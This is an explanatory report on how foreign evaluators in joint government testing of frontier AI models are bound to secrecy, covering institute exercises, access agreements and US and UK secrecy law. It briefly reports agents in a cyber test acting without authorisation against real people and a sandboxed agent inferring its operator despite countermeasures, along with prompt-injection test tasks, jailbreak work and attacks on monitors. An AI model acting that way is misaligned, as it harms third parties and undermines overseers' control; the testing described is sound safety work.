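# Binding Foreign Evaluators in Joint International Testing of Frontier AI Models

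## Who tests AI models across borders, and what they must keep secret

In joint international testing of frontier AI models, government bodies from two or more countries examine the same model and compare their findings. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers sometimes give outsiders pre-deployment access, which lets them test a model before its public release. An evaluator is any person or organisation that does the testing, and a foreign evaluator is one that works outside the developer's country.

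Foreign evaluators are common because a few countries host most of the leading developers. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, before release. The British testers worked under British law but held the secrets of companies based in the United States. Most of the legal difficulty in joint testing arises because the testers and the developers are in different countries.

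### The institutes and the Network

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (UK Tech News) interpreted the last change as a sign of its focus on national security. AISI is a directorate of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It cannot force a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that its access depends on the goodwill of developers, and that a White House request interrupted that access for 17 days in autumn 2026.

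The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 12 October 2026, when AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms the new initials. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the body now works on a different class of system. Nearly all the documents on joint testing predate the change, so "CAISI" below refers to this body at any date.

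CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. A foreign institute that shares material with CAISI is therefore working with a scientific partner that also serves US national interests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, lacks a permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. This could affect who else in Washington sees material from partner institutes.

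Both bodies belong to the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. France thus takes part both in its own right and through the EU. The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and states that one American aim in it is to "counter authoritarian influence".

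The Network mainly publishes advice on testing methods. Its first best-practice document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, advises third-party evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. Much of the closer cooperation is bilateral. AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 on joint tests, shared model access and transfers of expert staff. It has since made an agreement with the Australian institute and issued a joint statement with Germany, which has no seat of its own in the Network.

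### Three kinds of evaluator

An evaluator's secrecy obligations depend heavily on who employs them. Civil servants owe duties directly to the state. Contractors and seconded staff work inside an institute on different terms, and private organisations work from outside it.

AISI's technical staff are the clearest example of evaluators who are civil servants, though their route in is unusual. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows exceptions, and that AISI received approval to hire whole classes of specialist this way. It needed to hire quickly because firms competing for the same people normally take a week from application to first day. Such exceptions give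 departments specialist skills for a fixed period. AISI's technical staff already include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its evaluators will presumably return to the industry whose secrets they have seen, so a duty of secrecy that ended with the job would be of little use to a developer.

These civil servants do not have to be British. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says that AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Security vetting varies by role, but AISI's job notice *Expression of Interest* says that every recruit needs a criminal record check and the baseline clearance. It also states a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten,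 so a researcher who has just arrived may start with only the baseline clearance. AISI also announced a San Francisco office in 2024 and allows occasional remote work from abroad. A UK civil servant who is neither British nor American could therefore test an American model in California, where American police and courts would have direct power over them.

AISI also takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts. A seconded researcher still has an employer elsewhere, perhaps a university or a foreign institute, and a consultant may have other clients. Their duties come largely from the terms they signed. Whether a secrecy statute written for officials also covers them depends on the statute's definitions.

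Private organisations include Apollo Research and Faculty, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri name as part of the British field. Their article puts the industry's contribution to the British economy at more than £1 billion a year and cites a government estimate of nearly £20 billion by 2030 under the right policies. Some private bodies work with governments. NIST reports that CAISI has signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. US federal laboratories use this type of contract to work with outside partners. Others work for the developer and owe it secrecy under contract. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that giving company auditors access to technical information improves the assurance but raises the security risk, and that in-house auditors reduce this risk but are harder to regard as independent.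 The same reasoning applies to outside testers of models, so developers have a reason to limit what those testers see.

### What evaluators learn

An evaluator who tests only the public product learns what any paying customer could learn. Evaluators given deeper access also learn secrets, and who a leak would harm depends on the material.

| Material | What a leak would allow | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
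| Login credentials | Strangers could use an unreleased model or enter a test platform under the evaluator's name | The developer and the institute, until someone revokes the account |
| Non-public model versions | Rivals could learn what is coming and how good it is | The developer |
| How safeguards work | Attackers could plan a way round filters and monitoring | The developer, then the victims of misuse |
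| Unpatched weaknesses | Attackers could exploit the flaw until the developer fixes it | Users and the wider public, as well as the developer |
| Dangerous test questions | Readers could gain usable knowledge about weapons or hacking; developers could train models on the questions | The public, and every institute that relies on the test |
| Classified material | Hostile states could learn what a government knows, and perhaps how | The state that classified it, its sources and its allies |

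AISI's published work illustrates how deep this access can go. In November 2025 it reported on tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it described attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which watch for misbehaviour by a company's own AI, to find where they fail. Earlier that year it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Announcing such a technique warns developers, but attackers could use the working inputs if they were published before a fix.

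To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an evaluator needs expert-level questions and model answers, which are themselves hazardous. If they circulate, they may also enter the training data of later models, and those models' good scores would then reflect memory instead of ability. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute recommends withholding this kind of material, along with insights about jailbreaks, while being as open as possible about everything else. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what to share and what to withhold among the Network's open questions.

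The classified material in these tests comes mostly from governments. AISI has argued that state evaluators have an advantage because they can build national security information into their tests. A question based on intelligence about a real weapons programme may be secret even if the model being tested is on public sale. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, but it works on methods with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, so its daily work is close to classified material.

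A leak can also happen without a disloyal person. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, had worked out the organisation's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the research timeline, despite countermeasures. Later that year AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted, without authorisation, against real people and organisations. Secrecy laws allow people to be punished or sued, so they would apply to cases like these, if at all, through the evaluator who set up the test or the institute responsible for it.

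### The legal terms

A trade secret is business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This definition closely follows Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. All ten members of the Network belong to the WTO, so the core idea applies in each of them. A trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret. Because the owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, a developer that gives evaluators an unreleased model without a confidentiality agreement risks losing the protection altogether.

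Trade secret law suits an unreleased model or the design of a safeguard, but not a government's own pathogen questions, which are not business information and whose secrecy has no commercial value. It also gives the right to sue to the owner of the information, so if criminals use a leaked weakness to empty people's bank accounts, those people have no trade secret claim.

A memorandum of understanding, or MoU, is a written statement of what governments or other bodies intend to do together. It is usually not legally binding, so a partner who breaks it may lose trust and future cooperation but will not ordinarily be taken to court. To decide whether a document is binding, lawyers look at whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not at its title. The wording is evidence of that intent; British drafters, for example, write "will" in an MoU and "shall" in a treaty. MoUs cover very different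 relationships. AISI has a research MoU with Google DeepMind, a company, and CAISI has one with the General Services Administration, another US agency. Even a binding agreement between two governments would not by itself bind an individual evaluator, who has a duty only if a national law or a contract creates one.

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to enforce them there (jurisdiction to enforce). The classic authority is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The judges held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but they left states wide freedom to legislate about events elsewhere. Lawyers still dispute how wide that freedom is, but few question the limit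 on enforcement.

Suppose an evaluator in London sells details of an American model's safeguards. Congress may have made that a crime, and American prosecutors may bring charges, but they cannot send officers to London to make the arrest. They need Britain to hand the evaluator over, or they must wait for the evaluator to travel. Britain is the evaluator's home state, the country whose law and courts govern that person directly.

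Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body that an evaluator is competent and meets set duties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a version for Britain, in which AISI would help write the requirements and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, would certify the firms that meet them. Accreditation has effect only in the country that grants it, so an American developer or CAISI would be free to ignore a British finding. Recognition is another state's decision to rely on the finding without repeating the work, and mutual recognition is an agreement between states to do this for each other.

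Recognition alone does not let a state punish anyone abroad. It may give that state some leverage without extradition, because an evaluator that leaks could lose the accreditation its business depends on. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want "sovereign assurance" by domestic firms for critical national infrastructure, and a government that took this view would have little reason to accept another country's list of accredited evaluators.

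What can bind an evaluator in another country to keep these secrets, and where does enforcement fail? Could states accept each other's accredited evaluators, as they already accept each other's inspections and test results in some other fields?

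## What the joint tests shared and what each country kept to itself

The Network has run three joint exercises, mostly on models that anyone could download. The British and American institutes have also jointly tested two models before release, which exposed the institutes to developers' secrets. In each case the institutes have published who did the testing and roughly how they gained access, but much less about what testers in one country passed to testers in another.

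### The Network's three exercises

In October and November 2024, just before the Network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer, Meta, had already released the model for anyone to download, so the testers needed no special access. They used public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists these as GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, including some questions that the passage does not answer) and MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages and which only the Americans ran.

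The testers knew GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to separate strong models, but they wanted to learn whether three governments would get the same result from the same model. At first, the governments' results differed.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

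On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The three institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 after the correction.

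The gap in F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0 had a different cause. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gave. The American institute asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two institutes gave only basic instructions. No one had made a mistake, so the institutes discussed the trade-offs between the methods.

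To find out why Singapore's GSM8K result differed, the testers had to see each other's code and everything the model had written, not just the scores. Sharing this was harmless because the model was public and the questions were school mathematics. If two countries wanted to reconcile their pathogen tests in the same way, they would have to send each other dangerous questions and answers and, if the model were unreleased, its unpublished outputs.

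Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether models behave differently when questioned in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) identifies the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). Both have open weights, meaning that their developers have published the numbers that make up the models. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, and the network's members produced 6,000 new translated prompts across ten languages.

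Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Each member then had people check the answers in the languages it knew best, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese runs on their own systems. The human reviewers disagreed with the automated grades in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The exercise depended on sending model outputs abroad because no single institute had speakers of every language.

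The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which British testers ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks. One was Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and the other was France's internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts, which the British ran ten times each. Japan and South Korea translated the cyber tests, and other members, including the United States, helped with the analysis. Everyone used the same prompts and the same British software, Inspect, from the start, and the members found that this saved much of the work of aligning results that had slowed the pilot.

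The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the Network's largest test up to then. Nine of the ten members took part; the United States is not listed as a participant. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cyberattacks.

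*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the Singaporean strand. Of these, 148 came from public datasets, and Kenya wrote the other ten. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a third party. A third type was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so an agent that misbehaved could not harm anyone.

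Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and sent annotation guides to the other participants, who judged the results in their own languages. France and South Korea also ran variations. An agent failed if it carried out any part of the harmful activity. On innocent tasks, it also failed if it refused outright. About 40% of the runs in English passed. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. For a few combinations of model and risk, the rate reached 60–70%, compared with up to about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Two other models also graded the runs. Their grades differed from the human annotators' in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient.

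In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested two open-source models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the AI Office analysed the transcripts. The results were mostly about testing methods. Doubling the text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. In 13–40% of the failed tasks, the agents had run into faults in the virtual machines, so the tests may have understated their ability.

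On this evidence, the Network has had very few developers' secrets to protect. Llama, Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and the two models in the cyber strand were all open. The larger agent in the Singaporean strand and one of the two graders had closed weights, meaning the developer keeps the file and lets others use the model only through a service. Seah and colleagues do not name these two models, so an outsider cannot confirm that both were already on public sale, but the set-up required no more than a paying customer's access.

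The participants presumably know which models the letters A to F stand for. A developer whose agent passed barely a third of its safety tests would not want the public to know, but a leak would cause more embarrassment than danger.

France's internal benchmark is a more serious exception because it was a government's own test material and at least one other government had it. If the questions leaked, France would lose a working test. The Network's account mentions no conditions France attached to sharing them. Network members have therefore trusted each other with unpublished questions in an area where a leak would have done limited harm. As far as their publications show, they have not yet done so with pathogen questions or working jailbreaks.

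### The April 2024 memorandum

The British and American institutes began with a more ambitious plan. Their governments agreed an MoU on 1 April 2024, and the UK government published a short summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the next day. According to the summary, the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, work together on research, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". An institute can test such a model without the developer's permission, so the summary commits neither side to sharing pre-deployment access.

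UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice, goes further and includes an agreement to "share model access". The summary covers only the main elements of the MoU, so the full text may contain a provision on this. Sharing access could mean that one institute would let the other use a model it had obtained, or only that each would help the other to gain access. In the first case, a developer would have to rely on an institute with which it had no agreement.

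The summary also says that the institutes will share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts gives developers some control. If a company's contract with AISI forbids disclosure to third parties, the MoU does not authorise AISI to pass the company's information to the US institute. An institute that wanted to share freely would first need each developer's permission.

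The institutes first used the arrangement within three months. AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute under the MoU, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. Anthropic does not say whether AISI also shared transcripts or test questions, or whether the company had to approve the transfer, though it clearly knew about the transfer and was content to publicise it.

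CAISI announced its own agreement with Anthropic only in August 2024. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcoming the agreement and saying that the work would build on the earlier British test. The MoU had let American officials learn about an American company's model from British civil servants in June, before CAISI had any announced agreement with the company.

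### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In August, CAISI signed separate MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI that were to give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that CAISI planned to give both companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with AISI.

CAISI and AISI then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. CAISI had its own agreement with the developer in both cases. The terms of AISI's access are less clear. In their report on the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI, as the two bodies then called themselves, refer to "their agreements with leading AI companies" without giving the terms. AISI had also tested an Anthropic model in June without any American agreement to rely on. Each developer therefore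 probably gave each institute access separately.

These tests were less joint than the Network's pilot. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests"; the institutes did not run the same questions and reconcile their scores. The results show how differently the institutes treated their test material.

| Area tested in Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | AISI |
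|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions: well below human experts in most areas, but sometimes above them with software tools | Findings not published |
| Cyberattacks | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: solved 36% of "apprentice" tasks, against 29% |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks on improving AI models: average improvement score of 57%, against 48% | Private tasks: solved 66% of software tasks, against 64%, and 47% of general reasoning tasks, against 35% |
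| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks: got past the safeguards in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks: routinely got past the safeguards |

CAISI relied on public material in all four areas, while AISI relied heavily on its own. Because the tasks differed, CAISI's 32.5% and AISI's 36% on cyberattacks can be compared only with other models' scores on the same tasks, not with each other. Nothing in the published results indicates that AISI shared its 32 private challenges with CAISI. If it had, CAISI could have run them too, and the institutes could have checked each other's work as they had in the pilot.

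AISI withheld its biology findings from the public but may have shared them with CAISI. The MoU would be most useful for this kind of result, though neither institute has said whether AISI shared the findings.

Both institutes say they gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. They describe their work with each other more vaguely, as collaboration on methods and on interpreting findings. It would be hard to interpret a partner's findings without seeing some of them, so the institutes probably shared some results with each other before the release. Nothing more specific is public about the timing or detail of any exchange.

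US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed the same pattern with o1, running independent tests and giving OpenAI their initial findings before release. OpenAI supplied an early version that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public one and had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their own programs to get fair results. CAISI let each model attempt each of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times, and o1 solved 45% at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. AISI used the same mix of 15 public and 32 private challenges as before. On these, o1 equalled the best comparison model at "apprentice" level (46%) but did worse on easier tasks (79% against 90%). Only CAISI reported on biology.

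Some information about o1 reached other parts of the American government. Experts from the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at Cybench and commented on its strengths and limits. The account of this review mentions no British readers. A developer that gives an institute access may therefore be giving other agencies access too, and a partner government should expect that any results it sends to the institute may also reach those agencies.

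The two institutes shared testing software more freely than test material. For the o1 tests, CAISI adapted Cybench to run on Inspect, which AISI had written and released as open-source software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect too. Sharing software lets two institutes work in the same way without seeing each other's questions.

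### Separate agreements with the same companies

In 2025 both institutes worked with OpenAI again, this time on different problems. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, an attacker could under some conditions take control of a session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

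AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen weaknesses. For the tests, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions of the models, which answer requests that the public versions would refuse, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors users for misuse. A foreign government's staff saw some of OpenAI's most sensitive material. AISI got the material directly from OpenAI, so any breach would have been a matter between the company and a British institute.

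CAISI's agreements have since moved closer to national security. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

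The August 2024 announcement named AISI as a partner in advising the companies, but the May 2026 announcement does not mention any foreign institute. That omission proves little about the terms of the agreements. Still, CAISI needs more than the developer's consent to bring a foreign partner into a classified test, so the new arrangements probably make joint work harder where the results matter most.

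Microsoft signed agreements with the United States and Britain at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company and NIST will develop ways to probe AI systems for unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. In Britain, Microsoft will work with AISI on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. Microsoft also says it will pursue research with other countries' institutes and help advance testing methods through the Network. It does not say whether AISI may use the datasets Microsoft builds with NIST, or whether either institute may see the other's findings.

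Britain has a particularly close relationship with Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. In a December 2025 research agreement, the company also agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two sides plan joint publications (Google DeepMind, 2025). UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes this as adding to about two years of collaboration, including model testing. Because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, CAISI could be regarded as the foreign evaluator when it tests the company's models, although the parent company is American.

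Other British agreements cover more than testing. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the government had signed MoUs with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives as examples an Anthropic assistant for the government's website and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. The MoUs are about industrial cooperation at least as much as safety, and a tester's duty of secrecy may well rest on separate terms. They also did not guarantee access. In autumn 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not receive the two companies' new models.

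Even the list of models under test can be confidential. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that AISI had received early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". An evaluator could therefore reveal sensitive information, such as the existence of an unannounced model, just by saying what they were working on.

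### Promises between governments, and the Network's open question

AISI's newer agreements with other institutes mostly cover methods. Under the May 2026 MoU with Australia, the two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, conduct joint research and support the Network. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) does not mention access to models, and Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. AISI describes the purpose similarly, as collaborating on best practice and sharing research findings.

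A renewed partnership with Canada, announced in October 2026, comes closer to the sensitive material. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have long shared intelligence. Using their existing channels would avoid the need for new rules on secret findings, but those channels exclude six of the Network's ten members, including France, Japan and Singapore. Britain and Canada will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

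The Network has not settled what its members should share. They agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, but they also recognise that this openness can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. AISI, writing as the Network's coordinator, thinks this conflict matters less for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure. The Network's exercises have mostly tested such abilities, so its members have had little practice with the difficult cases.

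The best-practice document of July 2026 did not resolve the matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited it to automated tests that evaluators take from elsewhere. It left out attacks on safeguards, assessments by specialists and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, which are the tests most likely to involve hazardous questions or confidential access. The document advises evaluators to consider keeping benchmark questions or answers private, and to keep logs of everything the model received and produced. For analysing those logs, it refers them to a joint paper by AISI and CAISI. Its advice on running and debugging tests does not cover whether an institute in another country may read the logs.

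## Secrecy laws that bind evaluators at home

A government can most easily punish leaks by its own staff, whom it can dismiss and, if they are in the country, arrest. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore all forbid officials to disclose secrets they learn at work. Their laws differ on whether they protect companies' secrets as well as the government's own, and on how far they cover contractors and visiting and former staff.

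### The United States

The main American law is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Under the act, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose, without legal authority, what they have learned through their work about the "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" of any person or company. Violators face a fine, up to one year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

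CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the Act binds its employees. The Act protects foreign companies as well as American ones, so a CAISI tester who revealed a French developer's secrets would commit the same offence as one who revealed OpenAI's. It is less clear whether the Act protects foreign governments, because it covers any "person, firm, partnership, corporation, or association" and lawyers could argue over whether a government is a "person". AISI therefore could not be sure that the Act would protect private test questions it lent to CAISI.

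A British or Japanese official is outside the Act because the offence depends on who employs the leaker. Besides federal employees, the Act covers only a few small groups, such as private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency. A separate law extends it to people whom American state governments and universities temporarily assign to federal agencies. No such rule covers people on loan from other countries, so a British tester working at CAISI could repeat what they read there without breaking this Act. Most contractors are outside it too. The wording ("being an officer or employee") also does not clearly cover someone who leaks after leaving the government.

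Prosecutors seldom use the Act. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement data, counts two prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual section, says prosecutors must prove that the employee knew a law, regulation or agency policy forbade the disclosure. A developer cannot sue the leaker under the Act either, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it creates no private right to sue. In practice, the developer's main protection is that testers want to keep their jobs.

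The manual also mentions laws against stealing government property and leaking defence information, which carry heavier penalties of ten years in prison or more. These laws apply to foreign visitors as well as federal employees. However, the espionage provisions protect only information about national defence. A test question drawn from intelligence on a weapons programme could qualify, but the details of an ordinary unreleased model probably would not.

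### Britain

Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. Its main secrecy law for officials, the Official Secrets Act 1989, protects only certain classes of information, mostly about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. In most of these classes, an ordinary official commits an offence only if the disclosure is damaging.

The Act applies to Crown servants, who include all civil servants whatever their nationality, and to government contractors, who provide goods or services to ministers or the civil service. Staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI) are Crown servants. A consultant to AISI would normally be a contractor, and a researcher on loan from a university or a foreign institute probably would be too.

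Section 3, which covers confidential information obtained from another state, is the most useful part for joint testing. Prosecutors must show that the disclosure harmed British interests abroad or endangered British citizens there, or was likely to. A court may infer likely harm solely from the information's confidentiality, so prosecutors could probably meet this requirement if a tester leaked a partner institute's findings.

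Section 3 treats company secrets differently depending on who gives them to AISI. If CAISI sends AISI a confidential report on the weaknesses of an Anthropic model, the section covers the report. If Anthropic gives AISI the same facts directly, the section probably does not cover them, because Anthropic is not a state. Prosecutors could argue that a leak of those facts concerned international relations, but the Act defines that term around relations between states, and a company's product fits that definition poorly.

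Section 4 partly fills this gap by covering information whose disclosure leads to a crime or would be likely to. Prosecutors need not prove any other damage. AISI has much information of this kind, such as working jailbreaks and unpatched flaws that could help criminals, and leaking it could be an offence whichever company it concerned. An unreleased model's benchmark scores or launch date would help competitors but not criminals, so the Act would usually not protect that information.

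Anyone who leaks faces up to two years in prison, and an official who fails to take reasonable care of a protected document faces up to three months. The Attorney General must consent to most prosecutions. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, an older House of Commons Library briefing, put the number of prosecutions at fewer than one a year. Courts sometimes imprison leakers, and Oxford University Press's online supplement to *McNae's*, a media law textbook, describes several cases.

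The Act covers fewer people abroad. Outside Britain it applies to British citizens and to Crown servants of any nationality, so it would cover an Indian civil servant working at AISI's San Francisco office. Inside Britain it also covers former Crown servants, but the section on acts abroad does not mention them. On that wording, a tester who is not British could leave AISI, go home and leak its secrets without committing an offence under the Act. A foreign consultant, who is not a Crown servant, could do so while still working for AISI. AISI recruits internationally, so this is a realistic risk.

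The *National Security Act 2023* has far heavier penalties but applies only to leaks connected with a foreign power. The leaker must either intend to benefit a foreign government or act for one while knowing, or having reason to know, that they are doing so. Under Section 1, leaking information to which access is restricted to protect Britain's safety or interests carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the leaker's purpose is harmful to Britain. The offence applies to anyone anywhere in the world.

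Section 2 covers trade secrets and carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. The owner need not be British, which makes this the strongest British criminal protection for an American developer. If the whole act takes place abroad, however, a British national, resident or organisation must possess or control the secret. A tester who sold details of an unreleased model to a private competitor would commit this offence only if a foreign government was involved.

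The section also creates a problem for joint testing, because in British law the United States is a foreign power. On a literal reading, an AISI tester may commit an offence by giving CAISI a developer's trade secret to help the American government, knowing that the developer has not agreed. Section 3 of the 2023 Act, on assisting foreign intelligence services, has a defence for conduct under an agreement to which Britain is a party, but section 2 has no matching defence. A prosecution is hard to imagine, but an institute would be wise to get the developer's written consent before sharing anything.

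For ordinary leaks of company secrets, Britain relies mainly on staff discipline, contracts and civil claims for breach of confidence. In extreme cases, prosecutors have also used misconduct in public office, a common law offence that a 2025 bill proposed to replace. Parliament has set stronger rules for some other public bodies. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, staff of the financial regulators face up to two years in prison for disclosing firms' confidential information. The government created AISI without a statute, so AISI began without such a rule.

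### The European Union

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. This includes information about companies' business relations and costs. The duty protects foreign companies as well as European ones, and it binds staff of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that evaluates general-purpose models.

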